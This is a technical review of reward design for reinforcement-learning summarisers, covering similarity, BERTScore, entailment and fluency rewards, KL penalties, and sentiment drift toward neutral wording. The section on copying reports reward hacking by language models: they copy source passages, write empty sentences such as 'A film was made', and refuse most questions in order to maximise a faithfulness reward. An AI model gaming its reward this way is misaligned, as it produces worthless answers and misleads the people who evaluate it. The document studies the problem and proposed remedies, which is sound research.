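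In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) assembled the benchmark from several years of shared-task data, including headlines, image captions and forum posts. Each year's English training sentences averaged between 9 and 14 words. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the task as symmetric, since both sentences are of the same type, and contrasts it with matching a short query to a long document. Lei and colleagues compare a summary of a few sentences with up to 100 reviews, which is much closer to the query-and-document case. The correlation of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the reward is on the texts it scores.

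Length is also a problem because RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or somewhat under 400 English words for the summary and reviews together. A hundred reviews of 40 words each come to 4,000 words. Lei and colleagues do not say how they handled inputs over the limit, and their method affects what the reward measures. If their software cut off the excess, the reward was based on only roughly the first eight reviews, and a complaint in the fiftieth had no effect. If they split the reviews into pieces and averaged the scores, a summary of the most common points would score well and a rare complaint would count for little.

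The rating scale fits summaries poorly, even if the model applies it perfectly. A 5 means that two texts say the same thing, and a 4 means that only unimportant details differ. If important information differs or is missing, the rating is at most 3, which gives a reward of 0.6. Any short summary of 100 reviews leaves out a lot that some customer would call important, so even an excellent summary might deserve a reward of no more than 0.6.

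Even so, adding this reward to the stance reward recovered most of the ROUGE score lost by training on stance alone.

Similarity works more naturally when the two texts have comparable lengths. Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, shortened single sentences from news articles to between 8 and 13 words. They turned the sentence and its summary into vectors, $f(x)$ and $f(\hat y)$, and used the cosine of the angle between them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

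$$R_C(x,\hat y) = \frac{\cos\big(f(x), f(\hat y)\big) + 1}{2}.$$

They added this similarity score to rewards for fluency and for hitting a requested length. Their comparison of older systems shows that a higher similarity score doesn't always mean a closer match to human-written headlines. Keeping the first eight words of the sentence and deleting the rest gave a similarity to the source of 0.856, compared with 0.836 and 0.817 for two more elaborate systems that also select words from the source. But its ROUGE-1 against human-written headlines was only 21.40, compared with 26.01 and 26.88 for the other two.

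### Why a similar summary can still be false

Consider these two sentences:

- The Senate rejected the House's bill.
- The House rejected the Senate's bill.

A summary can cover the same topic as its source, use exactly the same words and get a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 100, but still be false because the words are in a different order.

Human raters using the STS scale would notice the difference, but the scale still gives partial credit for false statements. One of its examples pairs birds flying out of a nest with birds flying into it. This pair is rated 2, which becomes a reward of 0.4. Another example pairs a woman playing the violin with a young lady listening to a guitar. It is rated 1 because the sentences are on the same topic, which becomes a reward of 0.2. A true summary that leaves out important information can get a reward of at most 0.6, only 0.2 more than the pair about the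 birds.

A trained model is likely to overlook differences in meaning that the raters would notice, because shared words are such a good clue to similarity. In Cer and colleagues' 2017 contest, a baseline that only compared which words the sentences contained reached an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. A model that relies on shared words can miss a "not" or a pair of swapped names, since neither changes many words.

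A separate problem, which better training would not remove, is that the similarity ratings are symmetric. In another example from the scale, both sentences describe two boys playing a video game, but only one mentions that they are on a couch. The pair is rated 4, which gives a reward of 0.8. Leaving the couch out of a summary is ordinary summarising, but mentioning it when the source doesn't is fabrication. Both cases get the same rating because the raters judged the pair without treating either sentence as the source. RoBERTa reads the two texts in a fixed order, so its scores could depend on which comes first, but nothing in the training ratings would lead it to score an addition lower than an omission.

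Suppose customers wrote only that their boots are comfortable, and the summary adds that the soles came off. A symmetric score penalises this invention exactly as much as it would penalise leaving out a real report that the soles came off.

### BERTScore and overlap with a human summary

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, like ROUGE, but it can match words with different spellings. A language model gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and BERTScore pairs the word with the most similar word in the other text. For a summary with word vectors $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_m$ and a comparison text with word vectors $r_1,\dots,r_n$, precision and recall are

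$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(\hat y_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(\hat y_i, r_j),$$

and F1 combines them as it does for ROUGE. "Snug" can now earn credit for matching "comfortable". The Senate and House sentences would still score very well, because each word has a close partner in the other sentence.

Researchers usually compute BERTScore against a human-written summary. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, did so when they trained models to summarise conversations with GRPO. They began with BERTScore as the only reward, then added ROUGE, and then a reward for being about as long as the human summary. On Chinese customer-service dialogues, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

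| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.11 | 44.05 | 77.29 |
| BERTScore reward | 48.40 | 42.35 | 83.42 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE rewards | 58.80 | 49.75 | 83.50 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE and length rewards | 59.05 | 50.05 | 83.58 |

Training on BERTScore alone raised BERTScore by six points and lowered ROUGE-1 by almost three. Adding ROUGE as a reward then raised ROUGE-1 by ten points without lowering BERTScore, so the two rewards do not compete. The length reward made little difference. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Mei and colleagues did not train a model on ROUGE alone, so it is unclear how much BERTScore contributes to the combination.

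The table's measures are the ones that the training rewarded, so they also cannot show whether the dialogues support the summaries. Mei and colleagues tested this on SAMSum, a set of English chat conversations, by splitting each summary into claims and having a detector model check each claim against the conversation. When Qwen3 was trained with the three overlap and length rewards, 69% of its claims were supported if it reasoned before answering and 67% if it did not. For the human-written summaries the figure was 75%, so the models trained to resemble them were less faithful to the conversations.

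A fourth reward then raised the two figures to 84% and 80%, while ROUGE-1 fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points. For this reward, a judge model scored each summary on how well it covered key information (40% of the score) and captured what the speakers implied (30%), and on its faithfulness (20%) and brevity (10%). The experiment always used these four criteria together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the faithfulness criterion.

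### Checking whether the source implies the summary

Entailment has the direction that similarity lacks. A source entails a summary if a reader who accepts the source would conclude that the summary is true. Dropping the couch passes this test, and adding it fails. Pasunuru and Bansal had checked whether the human summary entailed the machine's. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, checked the machine summary against the source article itself, with the reward

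$$R_E(x,\hat y) = \log \Pr(x \text{ entails } \hat y).$$

The logarithm heavily penalises summaries that the classifier confidently rejects. A summary gets −0.11 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability of following from the article, −0.69 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. Roit and colleagues also applied a KL penalty.

The training data was XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues compared an 11-billion-parameter model trained by imitation with two versions of it that they trained further on the entailment reward. For 100 articles, three people also judged whether the article fully supported each summary and whether the summary gave the important content.

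| Training | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by people | Important content, by people | ROUGE-1 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 45.32 | 21.7 |
| Entailment, stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 44.80 | 20.1 |
| Entailment, weaker KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 41.77 | 17.7 |

The two entailment versions also differed in how randomly they sampled words, so the KL penalty does not explain the whole difference between them.

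The classifier was far more lenient than the human raters, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. But the improvement was about 30 percentage points by either measure, which suggests that the policy became more faithful and was not merely exploiting the classifier. The remaining errors were mostly small additions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. He had been an ambassador, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepts such additions because it relies on facts learned in its own training.

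The policy's summaries became safer partly because they contained less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the classifier changed its verdict on a summary during training. In 27 of them, the new summary omitted a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. In another 13, it replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. A model with only 220 million parameters lost much more information, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the human ones. In the large models' summaries, readers found more of the important content after training, so the loss seems to have been in the details.

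An entailment classifier can also catch a swapped name. During training, one summary about two men who swore on live television changed one man's name, and the classifier's label switched from entailed to not entailed. A similarity score would probably have changed very little.

Summaries of customer reviews are harder to check than summaries of news articles because reviews contradict each other. If sixty customers write that the boots keep water out and ten write that they leak, the reviews entail "Most customers found them waterproof" and "Some customers report leaks", but they do not strictly entail "The boots are waterproof". An entailment reward might therefore encourage a summariser to attribute opinions to customers, which would suit this task, but only if the classifier can judge a word like "most" across a hundred reviews. Like Pasunuru and Bansal's version, the reward would not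 penalise a summary for leaving out complaints.

Question answering is another way to check facts. A program writes questions about the summary, answers each one from the summary and from the source reviews, and compares the answers. For "Some wearers report blisters", it might ask what some wearers report. If the reviews don't give the same answer, the complaint is probably invented. The program can also detect omissions by writing questions about the reviews. If the summary can't answer one, it probably leaves something out.

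This method shows which words are wrong, so training can penalise those words, whereas an entailment classifier like the one Roit and colleagues used scores the summary as a whole. Question answering is slower, because every summary that the policy samples needs candidate answers, questions, two sets of answers and a comparison, while entailment takes a single pass through a model. Roit and colleagues used a question-answering score only for evaluation, and it rose from 41.1 to 54.8 under the weaker KL penalty. Because training had not rewarded that score, its rise is further evidence that the gain was real.

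### How models earn a faithfulness reward by copying

The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one. The summarisers on XSum did little of this, and the average length of the passages they took from the article rose only from about 0.8 to 1.0 words. With longer outputs, copying can become the main way to raise the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed this in long-form question answering. The task is not summarisation: the model receives a question and a few retrieved passages, and writes an answer of several sentences. But the reward could be used for summaries without any change. It is the share of an answer's $n$ sentences that the passages $P$ support, according to a checker model $g$:

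$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(y_s, P) \ge 0.5\big].$$

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words belong to sequences of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences are authored. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and the checker supports a fraction $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the authored ones, the reward equals

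$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the model can raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences itself. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2% of those it copied. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% raises the reward from 0.87 to 0.94. People who labelled answers in another dataset also found more errors in authored sentences (12.2%) than in copied ones (1.9%), so the difference is not a quirk of the checker.

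Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows the share of known correct answers that the model's text contains.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
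|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO almost reached the maximum reward while making the answers much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B copied hardly anything but exploited the reward in a different way. It wrote sentences such as "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8 while the share of correct answers fell to 0.5%.

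The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the answers became shorter and emptier and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger penalty would not solve this. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the answer's reward. An answer with a higher reward gains probability relative to answers with lower rewards, whatever the reason for its reward, and raising $\beta$ only makes the change smaller.

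The copy penalty reduced the reward for copied words by just enough to cancel the advantage of copying. The model then declined to answer most questions, since a refusal contains almost nothing that a checker could reject. DPO also increased copying, because the better-supported answer in a pair often contained more copied words. Even when Pham and colleagues used only pairs with about equal copying in both answers, the share of copied words rose to 44.9%.

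GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer, whether or not the model copied that sentence. Pham and colleagues sampled answers from the untrained models and calculated which sentences GRPO would make more likely. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise the probability of 76% of the authored ones that were both informative and supported, but also of 72% of the copied ones and 59% of the empty ones.

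### Giving credit sentence by sentence

Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A copied sentence gets zero, and so does one that the question alone supports. Any other sentence gets a credit that depends on the checker's probability $p$ that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}.$$

The credit is 0 up to a probability of 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at a probability of 1. GRPO then computes advantages across all the sentences in all the answers to a question, instead of across whole answers. If two answers contain five sentences in total, two with full credit and three with none, the mean credit is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each full-credit sentence then gets an advantage of 1.22 and each of the others gets −0.82, whichever answer it is in. This prevents a copied, empty or unsupported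 sentence from getting a positive advantage.

Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions. A separate judge model measured the share of authored sentences that the passages did not support. This share fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Averaged over the five sets, Qwen3.5-9B's share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%, its answers grew from 97 to 109 words, and its refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Human checkers found that the share of unsupported sentences in Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

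Removing each test showed that both were needed. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. Without the test for empty sentences, their share rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on the hardest set of questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The answers as a whole improved less than these figures suggest. When two judge models compared complete answers, the trained models won 51% and 49% of comparisons against the untrained ones, counting each tie as half a win. GRPO with a KL penalty did worse, winning only about 43%. People preferred the trained models' answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the untrained models' in 12, with the rest tied.

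The method also depends on its checker, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing would give 0.5. A close paraphrase passes the copy test because the test only matches exact words. Since refusals receive no reward, the trained models refuse less often even when the passages do not contain the answer.

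For review summaries, the test for empty sentences would need something else in place of the question. The manufacturer's product description might work, since "These are waterproof hiking boots" gives a shopper no information beyond the listing. The copy test would be useful because a sentence copied from one review, such as "this is my third pair", is fully supported but describes only one customer's experience.

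The support test is the hardest part to transfer. Pham and colleagues get around the checker's length limit by splitting long passages into pieces and using the highest support score among them. One supporting piece is enough for factual passages. With a hundred reviews, though, the same rule would give "The boots leak" full credit if a single customer had written it, so the summariser would still need a separate reward for how common each opinion is.

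## How is fluency protected, and what does that do to stance?

A summariser can keep the content and stance of its source and still write badly. In Paulus and colleagues' experiment, ROUGE rewarded the incomplete sentence "Lewis Hamilton has.", and a missing verb changes a similarity score only slightly. Researchers guard against bad writing with a fluency reward, computed from the summary alone, or with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. Both can also affect stance, and two papers from 2026 say the KL penalty makes summaries neutral.

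### A classifier trained on linguists' examples

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) to label text as grammatical or not. Their fluency reward is the probability that the classifier gives to "grammatical":

$$R_L(\hat y) = \Pr(\hat y \text{ is grammatical}).$$

The corpus in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) contains 10,657 English example sentences from linguistics textbooks and research. Most of the acceptability labels are the original authors' judgements, and 70.5% of the sentences are labelled acceptable. Linguists write such examples to isolate one rule, so the sentences are short, and a bad one usually has a single fault. "Maryann should leaving" has the wrong verb form, and "Kim persuaded it to rain" has an object that cannot be persuaded.

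Lei and colleagues' classifier agreed with the labels on 85% of held-out sentences, compared with about 70% for always answering "acceptable". Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences for Warstadt and colleagues and agreed with the labels 86% of the time on average, so the classifier reproduces the labels about as well as trained people do. Much of the remaining error may come from debatable labels, since the students' majority judgment contradicted 13% of them.

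The bigger problem is that a summariser's mistakes differ from those in CoLA. A policy trained to maximise a reward may stop halfway through a sentence, repeat itself or string keywords together, and linguists have little reason to write examples of that. Warstadt and colleagues also removed invented words and kept to the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of British English. A sentence labelled "acceptable" can still sound unnatural, as in "I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl."

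CoLA's sentences are also isolated, so a classifier trained only on them cannot learn that repetition across sentences is a fault. Lei and colleagues' model, trained with all three rewards, wrote a summary of the hiking-boot reviews that mentions good arch support in its first sentence and again in its fourth.

The same summary includes the line "Waterproof and breathable.", which has no subject or verb. CoLA contains nothing like it, because Warstadt and colleagues wanted every item to be a full sentence and expanded the fragments they found. For example, they turned "The Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is also ungrammatical. The classifier's score for "Waterproof and breathable." is therefore hard to predict. It might reject the line because some of the unacceptable sentences in CoLA have a word missing, or accept it because the three words go together well.

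Human raters marked the summary as fluent and grammatical, although all five of its sentences are fragments, including the complaint "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use." The imitation-trained model described the same boots mostly in full sentences, so on this product, training with a fluency reward made the style more fragmentary. Fragments suit the task because the human summaries in AmaSum contain lists of pros and cons.

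This one example does not show how the classifier scored the fragments, because the fluency reward was too weak to determine which summary earned the higher reward. Lei and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for stance. The new summary's polarity distance was 0.21 smaller than the old one's, so the change would have increased the combined fluency and stance reward even if the fluency score had fallen from 1 to 0. Across the whole test set, adding the fluency reward made little measurable difference.

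A good fluency reward for this task would accept "Waterproof and breathable." and reject "Lewis Hamilton has." If it rejected both, the summariser would learn to write "The boots are waterproof and breathable", which takes more words to say the same thing.

### The probability that a language model gives the text

The other common fluency reward uses a language model, which has read all kinds of text, including fragments. Hyun and colleagues based theirs on perplexity. For a summary of $n$ words,

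$$\text{PPL}(\hat y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})\right), \qquad R_F(\hat y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{PPL}(\hat y)}{\sigma_F}\right).$$

If the language model gives each word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The constant $\sigma_F$ controls how fast the reward falls as perplexity rises. With $\sigma_F = 50$, the reward at a perplexity of 20 is 0.67.

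Hyun and colleagues based their fluency reward on GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on news headlines. When they removed this reward, the ROUGE-1 of their eight-word summaries fell from 29.09 to 27.28. The reference summaries were headlines too, so the reward probably taught the summariser headline style as well as grammar.

The drawback is that this reward treats predictable writing as good writing. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a perplexity of 20, and the summariser replaces "painful", which had a probability of 0.1, with "excruciating", which has a probability of 0.001. If the other words keep their probabilities, perplexity rises by a factor of $100^{1/10}$, or about 1.58, to 32. The reward drops from 0.67 to 0.53, even though the sentence is just as grammatical.

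This matters for stance because people often express strong opinions in less common words. The training text also matters, because a language model fine-tuned on mostly positive reviews would assign higher probability to praise than to complaints. The fluency reward would then add to the bias that the stance reward is meant to remove.

Perplexity also isn't a reliable guide to what readers find fluent. On ten-word summaries, an older system that searches for the best selection of words from the source had the best automatic fluency score, 0.914, while Hyun and colleagues' model scored 0.886. Three native speakers compared the two systems on 100 texts. By majority vote, they found Hyun and colleagues' summary more fluent in 32 cases and the older system's in 10, with 58 ties, although the three often disagreed. Similarly, in the GPT-2 study on political bias, perplexity doubled while readers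 rated the text as more readable.

Neither kind of fluency reward uses the source text. "Most wearers report blisters" and "Few wearers report blisters" are equally grammatical and about equally predictable, so both rewards would give them similar scores whatever the reviews contain.

### Why a KL penalty also protects fluency

The reference model learned to write by imitating human summaries, so it gives broken sentences a low probability. The KL penalty turns that low probability into a charge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate for each word:

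$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\hat y_{<t}$ stands for the words written so far. Suppose the reference model gives a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has" a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the policy has learned to put one there half the time. The charge for that full stop is $\beta \log 5000$, or about $8.5\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.85, which would cancel most of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

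Splitting the penalty into two parts shows how it is related to a perplexity reward:

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,H(\pi_\theta).$$

The expectation acts as a fluency reward, with the reference model as the language model. Unlike GPT-2 in Hyun and colleagues' system, the reference model is conditioned on the source, so it gives a higher probability to an unusual word if the reviews call for it. $H$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many summaries. This term counteracts the tendency to choose only the most predictable wording. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It therefore penalises a policy for writing more blandly than the reference model as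 well as for writing more vividly.

Without the penalty, no term in the objective refers to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a language model for catalyst research, lists damaged language and drifting formats among the problems the penalty should prevent.

Experiments outside summarisation suggest that the penalty often helps. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a very large model to reason, removing the penalty made entropy collapse and the reward eventually crash, while training with it stayed stable. The effect was weaker in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where the rewards came from signals such as the model's own confidence. A small penalty of 0.005 only moderately reduced the collapse into useless outputs. In one case it prevented maximum-length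 outputs, but the model collapsed into short ones instead.

### Is the penalty enough without a fluency reward?

In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) trained a summariser for content moderation at Meta without a fluency reward. It writes one summary of an advertisement and another of the web page it links to. A second model reads only these summaries and decides whether the advertisement is misleading. The summariser gets a reward of 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise, and a KL penalty keeps it near its original behaviour. The full formula also has a faithfulness reward and a perplexity-based fluency reward, but Ahmed and colleagues set both weights to zero because they found the accuracy reward and the penalty "sufficient".

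Ahmed and colleagues report the accuracy of the moderation decisions, but no measurements of fluency or faithfulness. Accurate decisions are weak evidence of good writing, because the second model was retrained on the new summaries in each round and could have learned to interpret oddly written ones. The training was also light, with one pass through the data per round and updates to only a small set of added parameters. Longer training would give the summariser more opportunity to drift.

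Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that the penalty was not enough to keep the output fluent. They used GRPO to train models to answer questions and attach an honest confidence score to each sentence. After standard training, the models often failed to close a formatting tag and continued with nonsense. Adjusting $\beta$ and several other settings did not fix this.

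They then tried a gibberish penalty, which subtracted a point if more than 5, 10 or 20 words followed an unclosed tag. None of these thresholds worked, even with the penalty multiplied by up to five, so they dropped it. Changing the advantages did reduce the gibberish. Training gave extra weight to answers whose confidence scores matched the model's real confidence more closely than average, provided the model had also accurately predicted how close the match was. They base the reported improvement on reading the outputs and give no counts.

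The KL penalty may have done so little partly because the rewards were on a large scale. The weighted total could vary by about 20 points, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 was roughly as strong as 0.005 would be for a reward between 0 and 1. Even the highest value tried, 0.6, is equivalent to only 0.03 on that scale.

### Do summaries become more neutral?

The KL penalty discourages words that are improbable under the reference model, as emotional words often are. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (June 2026), Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues argue that this makes summaries more neutral than their sources, an effect they call sentiment drift. They developed the argument further in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026).

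Both papers use Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that express a clear sentiment. The researchers first trained the models by imitation. They then trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries, and used PPO to raise its score, with a KL penalty of one of three strengths. For comparison, they also trained models with DPO. A frozen classifier scored the sentiment of the results. The August paper gives these figures, to which the fourth column adds the percentage change:

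| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from imitation only | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

The August paper's headline figure is a 30–40% fall in sentiment variance, but the reductions in the three PPO rows range from 12% to 65%. The middle setting comes closest to the headline figure.

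Two other measurements suggest that the summaries lost some of their sources' stance after PPO. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the summaries have the same distribution of sentiment as their sources, rose from 0.082 after imitation to 0.145 after PPO. Three people who judged 50 pairs of summaries rated the PPO summaries as more neutral, with an average of 2.1 compared with 3.4 for the imitation-trained model.

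It is less clear what the variance measures, because the two papers define it differently but give the same four values in their tables on reducing the drift. The June paper defines it as the spread of sentiment scores within a text, and the August paper as the spread across the whole dataset. Low variance indicates a different fault under each definition. Within a text, it can mean that every sentence is lukewarm, while across the dataset it can mean that summaries of good and bad products sound alike.

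The results by language also conflict. Both papers conclude that Arabic, Finnish and Hungarian summaries lose the most sentiment. In the June paper, these languages have the lowest variance after training, at 0.40 to 0.43, and English has the highest, at 0.54. In the August paper, English has the lowest variance, at 0.121, and Arabic has the highest, at 0.187.

A fall in variance could sometimes be an improvement. The summarisers that Lei and colleagues studied exaggerated the majority view, and a model that makes good products sound perfect and bad ones terrible has too much variance across its dataset. Polarity calibration depends on whether each summary's polarity matches that of its own source, which neither paper measures.

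### Can the KL penalty be the cause?

Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause of the drift, because sentiment variance falls as the penalty grows. But a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the reference model, here the imitation-trained summariser, and a strong enough one should make the two identical. Instead, as $\beta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the gap between the policy's sentiment variance and the reference model's 0.210 grows from 0.026 to 0.137. The policy's ROUGE-L also moves further from the reference model's, from 0.4 points above it to 1.3.

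A small example shows what should happen. Suppose the reference model describes blisters as "painful" 30% of the time and "uncomfortable" 70% of the time, and the reward model scores "uncomfortable" higher by 0.1. Weighting each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$, as in Pham and colleagues' argument, gives the best policy:

| $\beta$ | Share of "painful" |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
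| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| Very large | 30% |

The reward makes the wording blander here, and the penalty limits this effect. If the reward had instead favoured "painful", a stronger penalty would have lowered that word's share, but never below 30%. The penalty pulls the variance towards the reference model's 0.210, so it cannot by itself reduce the variance to 0.073.

The DPO results have the same problem. A larger $\beta$ also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but the reported variance moves further away, from 0.168 to 0.141.

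The simplest explanation for the figures is that the labels are reversed. If the row marked 0.20 had the weakest penalty and the row marked 0.05 the strongest, the PPO results would look as expected. A policy under a weak penalty may also have exploited the reward model with exaggerated language, which hid a general trend towards neutral wording. Three settings can't rule this out, because variance can rise and fall over a limited range of $\beta$, but the reward would still be responsible for the neutral wording.

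### What the attribution figures measure

For their other argument, the researchers split the training loss into three parts: the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of each update. They then estimated how much each part raised or lowered the probability of emotional words over the course of training.

In the August paper, they write that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on these words. The table behind this figure gives each part a positive and a negative share:

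| Part of the loss | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Update limit | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to one, so 0.82 is the share of the KL penalty's own attribution that was negative. The penalty's share of all negative attribution also depends on the size of the three parts, which the table doesn't include. If they were equally large, the penalty's share would be $0.82/(0.58+0.82+0.75)$, or 38%.

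The June paper attributes 62% of the suppression of emotional words to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to the update limit.

Even if the 62% figure were correct, it would not show that the penalty made the summaries neutral, because the penalty opposes whatever change the reward produces. In the June paper, the reward's average score was 0.42 for positive words and 0.40 for negative ones, so it made both more likely. The KL penalty's scores were −0.31 and −0.34, so it held both back. On these figures, the summaries should have ended up at least as emotional as the reference model's, but their measured variance was lower.

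The formula for the attribution is also doubtful. In the August paper, the KL part of the loss is the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled summary. Its derivative with respect to the log probability of any word in that summary is exactly 1, whether the word is "excruciating" or "the", and whatever probability the reference model assigns to it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating a log ratio on fixed samples does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. If Krasitskii and colleagues computed the scores as written, the difference between emotional and neutral words must have come from another part of the calculation.

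### A weaker penalty on emotional words

Krasitskii and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call sentiment-aware KL regularisation. They multiply the charge for each word by

$$w_t = 1 - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t \text{ carries sentiment}].$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, emotional words receive 70% of the usual penalty, and other words receive all of it. In the August paper, a word counts as emotional if it appears in a sentiment lexicon or if a classifier labels it emotional with high confidence.

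| Training | Sentiment variance | Divergence from source | ROUGE-L | Reported reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 | – |
| PPO, full penalty | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 | – |
| PPO, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 | 18.2% |
| PPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 | 21.7% |

Variance and divergence both moved back towards the imitation-trained model's values, while ROUGE-L fell by no more than half a point. Human ratings also moved back, averaging 2.9 for the new summaries, compared with 2.1 for the full penalty and 3.4 for imitation.

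The reported reductions of 18.2% and 21.7% don't follow from the other columns. The most natural calculation is the share of the lost variance that the remedy restored, which is $(0.158-0.121)/(0.210-0.121)$, or 42%, for $\gamma = 0.3$ and 52% for $\gamma = 0.5$. Dividing the same gains by the imitation-trained model's variance of 0.210 gives 17.6% and 21.9%, the closest match to the reported figures. The divergence from the source fell by 23% and 28%. By most of these calculations, the remedy worked better than reported.

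Its success doesn't prove that the penalty was the cause, as the example with "painful" shows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy uses "painful" 14% of the time, less than the reference model does, so the penalty is raising the word's share. If training counts the penalty as part of the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did, weakening it by 30% for "painful" lowers that share to about 10%.

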